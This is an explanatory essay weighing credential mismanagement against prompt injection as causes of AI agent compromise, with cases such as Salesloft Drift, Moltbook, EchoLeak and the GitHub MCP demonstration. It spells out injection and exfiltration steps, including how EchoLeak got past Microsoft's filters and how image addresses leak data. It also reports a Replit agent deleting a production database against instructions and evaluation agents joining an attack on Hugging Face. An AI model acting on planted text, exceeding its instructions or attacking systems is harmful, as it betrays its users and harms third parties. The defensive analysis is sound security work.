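# Credential mismanagement and prompt injection: which compromises more AI agents

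## How an AI agent can be compromised, and what can be counted

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose which tools to use and then act on what they return. An agent can delete a file, send an email or pay a bill by itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions does harm through what people do with its answers. For most of these actions, an agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves the right to use a service, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a private key. Security writers often call credentials "secrets".

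Attackers have two much-discussed ways to compromise an agent. One is to obtain or abuse the keys and permissions it holds. Credential mismanagement makes this easier. It covers plaintext secrets (unencrypted credentials that any person or program with access to the file can read), long-lived tokens (which stay valid for months or until someone revokes them) and over-broad permissions (access that a credential or agent has but does not need for its task). The other way is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security rankings, audits and incident records differ on which matters more in practice, partly because they count different things.

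### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its context window is the text it can take in at one time. In an agent, the context window holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The program around the model passes it this context, and the model writes out an action, such as reading a file. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context. This loop repeats until the task is done.

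In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent failures offline to test what caused them. They ran their models in a loop of this kind, with one action per turn and a limit of 10 to 26 turns. Agents differ mainly in their tools. Coding agents run commands on a computer, browser agents fill in web forms, personal assistants handle email and wallet agents sign cryptocurrency transfers. In all of them, the model only writes text, and the surrounding program carries out the action and attaches the credential. The model can therefore use a key that never appears in its context window.

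Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it as open source in November 2024. Before that, developers had to write separate code for every pairing of an AI application with a service. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares the protocol to USB-C, a single plug that replaces many. The agent contains an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to the agent and often holds a credential for the service behind it. Some servers run on the user's machine, and others run at a web address that belongs to the service.

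An agent skill is an installable package of instructions, usually with code, that adds an ability to an agent. In the open Agent Skills format, it is a folder that contains a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions, and may also contain scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt. If a skill seems relevant to the task, the model reads the whole SKILL.md into its context. It may then open other files or run the scripts, which it can do without loading their code into the context. A skill's author can therefore compromise an agent through text that the model takes as guidance or through code that runs on the machine. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct Claude to send data out, and recommends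 reading the bundled files before installing a skill from a less-trusted source.

### Where the credentials sit

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the credentials that skills handle into nine types. API keys and cloud credentials identify a caller to a service. OAuth tokens grant limited access to an account after its owner signs in and agrees. Session tokens keep a user signed in. The rest are database logins, passwords, encryption keys, private keys for logging in to remote machines, secrets that one service uses to verify messages from another, and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

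Many access tokens are bearer tokens. Under *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which specifies how these work on the web, any party that possesses the token can use it without proving anything else. A copy works as well as the original, so it matters a great deal where the token is stored.

A coding agent's keys are often stored in a configuration file. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent, gives commands for adding a server that include the key itself. The command saves the server's entry in `~/.claude.json` in the user's home folder or `.mcp.json` in the project folder. Developers who want to share a server with their team commit `.mcp.json` to the project's repository, which also shares any key typed into it. Claude Code also accepts a reference to an environment variable, a named value that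 a program receives from the system when it starts. This keeps the key out of the shared file, but other software on the machine can still reach it. Chen and colleagues note that many skill frameworks run a skill's code directly on the user's computer, where it can read environment variables and credential files without asking permission for each one. Security researchers call this ambient authority.

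A browser agent may not need a key stored in a file, because the browser can keep the user signed in. In September 2026, Australia's government began an investigation because one of OpenAI's agents had entered its health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. Wang and colleagues recreated the event with simulated data, using agents built on five current models. The agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of 30 control runs without the suspected cause.

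Agents that run on a vendor's servers cannot access files on the user's laptop. When a user connects an account to such an agent, the vendor stores the token in its cloud, alongside other customers' tokens. The user has no file to leak, but a thief who gets into the store may take many people's tokens at once.

### One token, two routes

Suppose a developer, Ana, runs a coding agent on her laptop. The agent connects to her company's code host through an MCP server, and Ana has pasted the server's access token into the configuration file in the project folder. The token never expires and gives read and write access to every repository the company owns, including a private one with the payment code. Each morning the agent reads new bug reports on the company's public repository, where anyone can file them, and tries to fix the bugs.

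Ana's token could be stolen if a colleague publishes the project folder as a sample and forgets that the configuration file is in it. A stranger who searches public code for strings shaped like tokens could then find it and, from his own computer, use it to request the payment repository from the code host. Because the token is valid, the host returns the code. Ana's agent may be switched off the whole time. The theft involves no model and leaves no trace in the agent's logs.

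Suppose the file stays private and the stranger files an issue instead. It begins as an ordinary bug report, but further down he tells automated assistants that reproducing the fault requires copying the payment repository's files into a comment. When the agent fetches the issue, this text enters its context window alongside Ana's instructions. Because a model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, it may act on the stranger's paragraph. If it does, it calls the tool that reads files, the MCP server attaches Ana's token, and the code host returns the payment code. The agent then posts the code in a public comment, where the stranger reads it without ever having seen the token.

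This second attack is called indirect prompt injection because the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as web pages, emails, support tickets, documents or the output of other tools. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the agent's own input.

The stranger gets the same code either way, and the code host's records would show the same token used to request the same files, perhaps from a different network address. Revoking the token stops the theft, but Ana's agent would still follow the instructions in the planted issue once it had a new token. Deleting the issue prevents that, but someone who had already stolen the token could still use it. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the payment code safe in both cases.

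The routes can also be combined. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, notes in its draft list for MCP that attackers may retrieve tokens through prompt injection. The stranger could use the planted issue to ask the agent for the contents of the configuration file, then continue from his own computer as in the theft.

### What counts as a compromise

The definition of compromise has to include the theft of an agent's credentials as well as the takeover of its behaviour. If it covered only takeover, hardly anything except prompt injection and malicious components would qualify, which would decide the comparison in advance. The theft in Ana's case therefore counts as a compromise of her agent, even though nobody touched the agent itself.

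Datasets differ in what they count as an agent incident. Wang and colleagues include an event only if the agent itself used a tool and that action caused harm or fulfilled an attacker's aim. The theft of Ana's token would not count, however much code the company lost. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, has a wider scope. It records separately whether the agent acted, whether the AI system was the target, or whether a person acted on the system's output, so a theft from an agent can be included as an attack on the AI system.

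The same collections include two other kinds of event that are not compromises in this sense: accidents, and attacks that agents carry out without being hijacked. In July 2025, a coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. No attacker was involved. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were pursuing their evaluation tasks, and nobody had hijacked them or directed the attack.

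The compilers have good reasons to include such events. Wang and colleagues want to know why agents cause harm. An agent may delete a database because its model was careless, because it had too much authority or because it misunderstood the task, and each cause needs a different fix. Kumar and colleagues want to help people design safety tests, and tests made only of attacks would not cover the 92 failures in their registry that had no adversary. But including these events distorts the percentages when the aim is to compare attack routes. If 60 of 100 incidents are accidents and 10 are prompt injections, prompt injection accounts for 10% of the incidents but 25% of the attacks.

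Accidents are still somewhat relevant to permissions. The Replit agent could delete the production database because it held production credentials, and an attacker in control of the agent would have had the same power. But accidents can't be used to estimate how often attackers gain such control.

### Four quantities that go by the name of prevalence

An exposure is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Chen and colleagues counted exposures when they found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills (about 3%) from a public marketplace. That count doesn't measure how many of the leaked credentials were stolen.

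A demonstrated attack is one that researchers carried out on a real product to show that it works. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the message. Kumar and colleagues code this attack, known as EchoLeak, as demonstrated because no one documented harm to a customer, although the paper on it has "real-world" in its title.

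An attempt is an attack that someone tries outside a test, whether or not it succeeds. An incident in the wild is an event outside a test in which real harm occurred. Sources often combine the two. For example, the class that Kumar and colleagues label "in the wild" includes attempts, and 92 of its 110 records involved real harm.

A set of invented figures shows how far the four can diverge. Imagine 1,000 coding agents like Ana's, observed for a year.

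| Invented count | Stolen or abused credentials | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 300 | 40 |
| Demonstrated attacks | 2 | 12 |
| Attempts | 50 | 400 |
| Incidents in the wild | 5 | 4 |

An auditor counted exposures by scanning the agents' files and found 300 plaintext tokens and 40 installed skills with hidden instructions, so credentials lead by more than seven to one on this count. A count of published research would put prompt injection ahead by six to one, and would also be correct. Attackers try injection eight times as often, but only one injection attempt in a hundred succeeds, compared with one credential attempt in ten. The result is five credential incidents and four injection incidents, and two more reports of injection could reverse that order.

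The figure of 40 depends heavily on how the auditor defined an exposure. If every agent that reads text from strangers counted as exposed to prompt injection, the number might be 900, and injection would lead on exposures too, even though the agents themselves hadn't changed. Auditors have a practical reason to prefer the narrower count. A scanner can find a plaintext token because it is a string in a file, but someone has to try a planted paragraph on a model to find out whether the model will obey it.

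Published demonstrations probably overrepresent prompt injection, because researchers can publish a new way to hijack a well-known assistant but gain little by showing that a copied bearer token works. Jones and Hardt's 2012 specification already defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use.

Counting incidents also has limits. A company that finds its code on a stranger's website may never learn whether the thief used a copied token or a planted issue. A low count is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because it could mean that nobody tries that route or that attackers try it constantly and defenders nearly always block them.

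Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate unless someone also knew how many agents were running and for how long. Kumar and colleagues do not have those figures and say that their counts cannot be used to estimate prevalence. They also count each event or campaign as one record, whatever its size. One record covers a research project that found 11,908 exposed credentials that worked, each of which an audit of exposures would count separately.

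## The case that mismanaged credentials matter most

Researchers who study identity and secrets tend to see stolen credentials as the larger danger to AI agents. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, argues that "the trick only decides whether an incident starts", while the damage depends on what the agent can reach. An attacker gains little by hijacking an agent that has no valuable access, and can use a valuable stolen credential without hijacking the agent at all. OWASP's draft list of MCP risks also ranks token mismanagement first.

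### Why thieves want credentials

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a new way for agents to sign in to services. Coding agents now inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as a code host token, a cloud login or a token for publishing software packages. Ganesan objects that these are all bearer secrets, so a thief who copies one can do anything it allows from their own computer.

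A thief with a valid token doesn't have to fool a model. The service will accept the token every time, whereas a model may ignore planted text. GitGuardian gives the example of Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through malicious software packages. The company analysed 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets on them. Most of the machines were servers that build and test code automatically, and the malware didn't need to manipulate an agent on any of them.

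Even an attack on an agent's own software can bypass the model. In February 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious repository redirect the program's requests to an attacker's server. When a developer opened the repository, Claude Code sent those requests with the developer's API key attached, before asking whether the developer trusted the repository. Anthropic had fixed the flaw before Check Point disclosed it.

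Stolen keys also stay useful for a long time. GitGuardian rechecked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. An O'Reilly article cites a survey of 500 American security practitioners by CyberArk, an access-management company, in which 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was always on. Only 1% had fully adopted just-in-time access, which grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it afterwards.

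Agents also bring many credentials together. An agent that fixes bugs, updates a database and deploys code needs access to all three systems, and its keys often sit unencrypted in settings files and command histories on one machine. Vendors that host agents keep many customers' tokens in one store.

### From a copied token to a takeover

Suppose Ana, the developer in the earlier example, installs a package that contains malware. The malware runs under her user account, so it can open her configuration file and send the plaintext token to an attacker. The token gives him write access, so he could copy the company's code and rewrite the project instructions that Ana's agent reads each morning, which would give him control of the agent too.

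Ana's token never expires, so every forgotten copy works until she revokes it. If it expired after an hour, a stranger who found it in an old backup couldn't use it. Deleting the token from the current version of a shared file doesn't help much, because the repository keeps the earlier versions.

Rotation means replacing a credential at regular intervals and cancelling the old one. Without it, a key can keep working after the project that needed it has ended. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes such a case at Klue, a market intelligence company. On 11 June 2026, attackers entered Klue's systems with an API credential that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned. Klue could have blocked this way in by cancelling the credential. The attackers added code that collected the OAuth tokens connecting Klue to its customers'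 accounts at Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. With those tokens they took business contacts and price quotes from Huntress, a security company, which received an extortion email five days after the break-in.

Short-lived access tokens, one of the usual fixes, limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. But many services also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who copies the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token.

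With OAuth, Ana could sign in to the code host and approve access to only the public repository, instead of pasting in an all-purpose token. Ganesan points out that the version of OAuth that MCP uses supports limits and expiry dates, but still issues bearer tokens by default and doesn't specify where the agent's software should store its keys.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key and attaches it to the agent's requests, so malware that searches the agent's files finds no key to copy. But the key in the broker is usually still a bearer token, so anyone who breaks into the broker can copy the key and use it. A hijacked agent can also keep sending requests through the broker without seeing the key.

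Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, makes a copied token useless by itself. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private. The service ties the token to this pair and requires the software to sign each request with the private key. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature, but if the private key is in a file next to the token, the thief can take both.

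Hardware-bound keys prevent that, because a security chip creates the private key and never releases it. Malware on Ana's laptop could still use the chip to sign a request, but a stranger couldn't copy the key to his own computer. Ganesan's design signs requests only from programs that it launched. This check is weaker than the chip's protection, since most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request.

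### The theft from Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on businesses' websites. Customers could connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025, a thief used Drift's OAuth tokens to take data from connected accounts.

Salesloft traced the theft to its account at GitHub, a code host. According to the company's statement, quoted in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the intruder had access as early as March 2025 and downloaded code over several months. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. When Salesloft published the statement in September 2025, it had not explained how the intruder got into either system.

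Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The investigators concluded that the main aim was to collect more credentials. Tokens for Drift's email connection also gave the thief access to a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

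One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the breach. The thief entered its Salesforce account on 12 August with a stolen credential and spent several days learning how the data was organised. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the breach six days later. A token that expired after an hour would still have lasted long enough for the export, but the thief would have needed new tokens for the days of preparation.

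The identity software company Okta also used Drift, and the thief tried one of its tokens too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that this failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. This is some of the best evidence for the credential view, because the same supplier lost both companies' tokens, but Okta was protected by its limit on where a token could be used. According to CyberScoop, many companies don't set such limits because the work is manual and needs help from every vendor involved.

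Criminals kept using the stolen data after Salesloft revoked the tokens. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, and IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) relays reporting that the attackers were using data from the Drift theft. In late 2025, thieves also stole tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*, a member of the group told reporters that they had used secrets from the Drift theft to get into Gainsight, but the evidence for that link is the word of a criminal who had a reason to boast.

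The Drift case shows that stolen tokens can harm hundreds of organisations, but its connection to AI is weak. Nobody has reported that Drift's language model played a part in the theft, and an ordinary sales program with the same access would have lost its tokens the same way. The case counts as a theft of an agent's credentials, but it doesn't show that credentials are easier to steal from agents than from other software.

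### The open database at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and send each other messages. Its founder said an AI wrote all the code. In January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a key to the database. The database provider designs this key to be public and relies on separate rules to control which records each visitor can read or change, but Moltbook had not set those rules. Fortune (2026) reported that people who weren't logged in could also change the data.

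The researchers found about 1.5 million API tokens, one for each registered agent, along with more than 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Some private messages contained plaintext OpenAI keys, which could give a thief access beyond Moltbook. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and he closed the last gap a little over three hours later.

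Wiz didn't report that anyone had stolen the tokens, so on this evidence Moltbook is an exposure rather than an incident in the wild like Drift. The fault was not hard to discover, since another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found it independently. The figure of 1.5 million makes the exposure sound larger than it was. About 17,000 people owned all the agents, and anyone could register huge numbers of them with a simple program. Each token gave control of a Moltbook account, which is much less than control of the owner's computer or email.

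Wiz's researchers changed a live post to prove that they could, and warned that an intruder could have planted prompt injections for thousands of agents to read. They considered this a far greater risk than the exposure of data alone. People often cite this case for its leaked tokens, but its weak access control would also have made prompt injection easy.

### Ganesan's failure classes

Ganesan sorts the weaknesses of agent credentials into four classes. *Ambient bearer secrets* are keys that any program running alongside the agent can read and that work from anywhere. *In-agent controls* are safeguards that run inside the agent, so content that subverts the agent can also turn them off. *Over-broad scope* means a credential allows far more than the task needs and lasts far longer than the task requires. *Missing attribution* means a service can't tell the agent's actions from its owner's,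 or link an action to the person who approved it. Ambient secrets and over-broad scope are forms of credential mismanagement, while in-agent controls are a fault in how developers build agents.

The classes come from five cases. Ganesan also judges how each attack would have fared against the proposed authenticator, which would keep a separate hardware-bound key for each service. A person would sign a list of permitted services and actions, and the most dangerous actions would need fresh approval on that person's device.

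| Case | How the attack worked | Weakness Ganesan identifies | Expected result with the authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, 2025 | Planted issue made an agent publish private code | One token covered every repository the user could reach | Contained |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | Crafted pull-request title made agents leak secrets | Secrets were available in the agents' environment | Blocked |
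| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Crafted branch names and settings files bypassed safeguards | Safeguards ran inside the agent | Contained |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | Malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines | Any local program could read the keys | Blocked |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025–2026 | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through packages | Long-lived tokens worked from any machine | Blocked |

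The expected results are Ganesan's own estimates, since nobody has yet built a full version of the authenticator.

Ganesan chose five cases that involved coding agents or developer credentials, had public analyses and illustrated different ways of failing. Credential problems were therefore likely to appear in all of them, and a set chosen for variety can't show which kind of failure is most common. The cases establish that credential problems contribute to real attacks, but we can't infer from them what share of agent compromises begins with a credential.

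The GitHub MCP and Comment and Control attacks both began with injected text, so they don't support treating credentials and prompt injection as entirely separate causes. Ganesan argues that prompt injection makes bearer secrets more dangerous for agents than for human developers, because an agent may treat anything it reads as a command. Ganesan also concedes that an attacker who steers the agent could still misuse any service that the signed list allows. Better credentials would limit the harm from such an attack but wouldn't prevent the hijacking.

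### Unused keys

Many leaked keys may never be used, in which case their number is a poor measure of how often agents are compromised. Cloudflare's experience gives this objection some support. When the company searched the stolen support cases, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted in. The thief had held the tokens for more than a week before Cloudflare replaced them, but the company found no suspicious activity involving any of them.

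People who hold the credential view can reply that misuse of a valid token is hard to detect. Microsoft studied a year of attacks on Salesforce customers, some of which used tokens stolen from vendors. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026), the traffic looked like ordinary use and barely showed up in sign-in monitoring. The Grubhub extortion suggests that thieves may also wait, so a key that nobody has used after a month isn't necessarily safe. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) recommends that companies assume attackers will find their secrets and restrict each secret to a known place or program.

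These replies are good reasons to replace a leaked key quickly, but they don't show what fraction of leaked keys leads to harm. If attackers use one exposed key in a thousand, they will use about ten of the 10,000 keys an audit finds, and prompt injection could still cause more compromises.

### Commercial interests

Several of the companies that make this case sell products that address the problem. GitGuardian's article ends by describing its own products for finding and revoking secrets, and Okta sells tools that support DPoP. O'Reilly's figures on standing access come largely from surveys by access-management vendors. These vendors all have a reason to publish their most alarming results and to describe incidents with several causes as credential problems.

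Vendors' commercial interest in emphasising credentials matters less for the facts of the Drift theft. Salesloft hurt its reputation by admitting it had lost the tokens, and Cloudflare published an embarrassing account of its losses. Google and Okta independently described attempts from the same period. Okta had a reason to advertise its success, but the control it credited was a setting in Salesforce's product. Companies that sell defences against prompt injection have a similar incentive to emphasise prompt injection. The vendors' surveys and judgments about root causes deserve more suspicion than their incident timelines, which victims and investigators can check against their own records.

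## The case that prompt injection matters most

Okta escaped the Drift theft because Salesforce rejected the stolen token when it came from an unapproved IP address. That restriction would not stop a hijacked agent, which sends its requests from an approved address. Even if a company encrypts its agent's token and replaces it every hour, an attacker can still plant text that makes the agent use the token. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," says Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads research at the security company Ox Security, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

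Prompt injection is also easier than stealing a token, which requires finding a leaked copy or breaking into a machine that holds one. The attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it, and anyone can post to a public bug tracker or send an email.

### Why no patch removes the flaw

A language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, points out that nothing in the sequence marks one stretch as the developer's standing instructions. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow the labels. But the labels are tokens too, and the model follows them through a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

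Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them because the website had pasted the form's text into its own command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which have to interpret a document's words to do anything useful with it.

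In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives a stranger's content the authority that belongs to its user. This supports the claim that many different-looking attacks exploit the same flaw. The survey can't show how often attackers use the flaw, because it covers mostly academic papers and leaves out most vendor advisories. Chu also classified the papers without a second person to check the results.

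### From planted text to stolen data

An indirect injection that steals data usually goes through these steps:

1. The attacker picks a place that outsiders can write to and the agent reads, such as an inbox, a calendar or a web page.
2. The attacker puts instructions there, either disguised as ordinary content or hidden from human readers, for example in white text on a white page.
3. The user gives the agent a normal task, such as summarising the day's email, and the planted text enters the context window.
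4. The model takes the planted instructions as part of its task and writes a tool call, perhaps to open a private file that the agent has permission to read.
5. The file's contents are now in the context window. The model writes another action that sends them somewhere the attacker can read.

A hijacked model could complete the last step with an email or a public comment, but a web address also works. When a program loads an image from a website, the site's owner can see the full address it requested. The model can write an image address that points to the attacker's server and has private data at the end. If the user's chat window loads the image automatically, the request sends the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

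To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that can open private files or messages, reads text that strangers wrote and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can leak data after a single successful injection. Other kinds of harm require fewer of these conditions. For example, an attacker who wants an agent to delete files doesn't need it to read private data or send anything out.

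The steps can also be far apart in time. Some agents keep a long-term memory, and Chu describes how a document from a routine web search could corrupt it and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Deleting the original document would not repair the agent's memory.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security company Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches a user's email and documents for material relevant to a question and adds it to the context window, so a stranger's email can end up there.

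*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how a prompt injection sent by email got past Microsoft's protections. The email evaded a classifier trained to spot injected instructions. Copilot also removed suspicious links from its answers, but it missed a less common link format in which the address is separate from the text that refers to it. The attack used an image, which loaded without a click. Finally, a content security policy limited the sites from which the page could load material, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would pass requests on to other sites, so the data could leave through that service.

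The attack involved no stolen credential. Copilot is designed to read the user's email and files, and it used the access it already had, so storing tokens more securely or replacing them faster would have made no difference.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public in June. No real-world attacks using it are known. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI attack* reported Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed user data. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's catalogue entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces. CISA made that assessment three days after the flaw became public, so it is weak evidence about anything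 discovered later.

Microsoft's patch stopped EchoLeak, but no patch removes the underlying flaw, which is that the model reads strangers' emails and its user's requests as one sequence. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ordinary web security can still limit the damage. If the Teams service had not been on the list, the email might still have hijacked Copilot's answer, but the data could not have left by this route.

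### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Ana's planted bug report resembles an attack that the Zurich security company Invariant Labs carried out in May 2025. For the company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner connected the Claude Desktop app to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. Their demonstration account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories. They planted instructions in an issue on the game's repository, then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

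The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public game's repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and the names of the user's private projects.

The MCP server worked as intended. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server acts through the user's account, so the agent could see the private repositories too. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. A token that expired after an hour wouldn't have helped either, since the agent carried out the whole attack in one session. A token limited to the game's repository would have kept the private data safe, so the attack depended on broad access as well as on injection.

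There are no publicly known cases of this attack being used in the wild. But the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a copy of Invariant Labs' article among its reports. Anyone who counted those reports as incidents would include a case with no known victim.

The same pattern reappeared in July 2026. According to Curity, which sells access management software, researchers at Noma Security found that a planted issue could make GitHub's Agentic Workflows leak data from private repositories. More than a year had passed, and this time the weakness was in GitHub's own agent product. That is good evidence that the flaw persists despite individual fixes, although this was again a demonstration.

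### Six of OWASP's ten categories

In June 2026, OWASP gave this view some institutional support in its survey of agent security, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The survey accompanies OWASP's list of the ten main risks to agents, and OWASP maps prompt injection to six of them. The 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, but the new one cites software flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. These details come from Help Net Security's article *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, whose headline makes a much stronger claim.

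The headline doesn't follow from the mapping. Injection can contribute to failures in six of OWASP's ten categories, but those failures may be rare or common. If 70 of 100 incidents belonged to the other four categories and injection started half of the remaining 30, it would have started only 15% of the incidents, even though it maps to six of the ten categories.

Most categories also have several possible causes. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as reasons an agent may misuse its tools. The identity and privilege abuse category is largely about leaked credentials, and a stolen publishing token can also cause a supply-chain compromise. Someone who mapped credential problems and excessive permissions in the same way might also reach six categories.

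Help Net Security's own examples don't support the headline much better. They include:

- the LiteLLM compromise, in which the attacker stole a token for publishing the package
- postmark-mcp, an MCP server whose publisher released fifteen clean versions and then added a line of code that sent data out
- a flaw in widely used MCP software that let attackers run code remotely
- flaws in the coding agents Cursor and Codex CLI that weakened the limits on what the agent could run
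- the Replit deletion, which involved no attacker.

None of the article's examples clearly begins with planted text, although the article presents prompt injection as the technique that connects most of the incidents. An injection could exploit the Cursor or Codex flaw, but the article doesn't describe one that did.

The report's survey of software projects can't fill this gap. It counts the security advisories for 53 agent projects, 28 of which are coding agents. The automation platform n8n had the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. An advisory is a notice of a known flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance for Security Teams*, OWASP observed that the number of advisories seems to rise with a project's popularity and how active its community is.

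The mapping supports the claim that solving injection would reduce several kinds of risk at once, which is more modest than the headline. To support the headline, someone would have to collect incidents regardless of cause and find that injection started more than half of them.

### Defences and their limits

Developers can train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) reports an experiment in which more training attacks produced a weaker defence. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automatic attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each set, then tested both versions with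 three attacks that were in neither set.

In the worst case, 19 of 40 attacks succeeded against the version trained on the larger set, compared with 11 against the other version. Forty tasks is a small test, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But the version trained on the larger set did worse in three of the four setups they tried. The researchers think one reason is that the tools reworded the same few tricks, so the model was trained on many copies of the same attack and few new ones.

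The team's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Standard attacks almost never worked on agents trained this way, but attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

A filter scans incoming text and removes anything that looks like an injection. Attackers can reword their text until it passes, as the EchoLeak email did, and Invariant Labs says that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its planted issue. Stricter filters can also keep the agent from finishing its work. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16% of the time. PromptGuard discards the whole document when it finds something suspicious, so if an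 attacker hides a line in an invoice, the agent loses the invoice too.

**Separation.** Other defences limit what an injection can do if it succeeds. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent work without human approval only if it has at most two of the three properties in Willison's trifecta. Invariant Labs suggests restricting the agent to one repository per session, and sells the software that applies this rule. The rule would have stopped the attack the company demonstrated. The program around the model enforces it, so the planted text can't override it. But the text could still make the agent damage the repository it is allowed to use, and a developer whose task involves two repositories would have to relax the rule.

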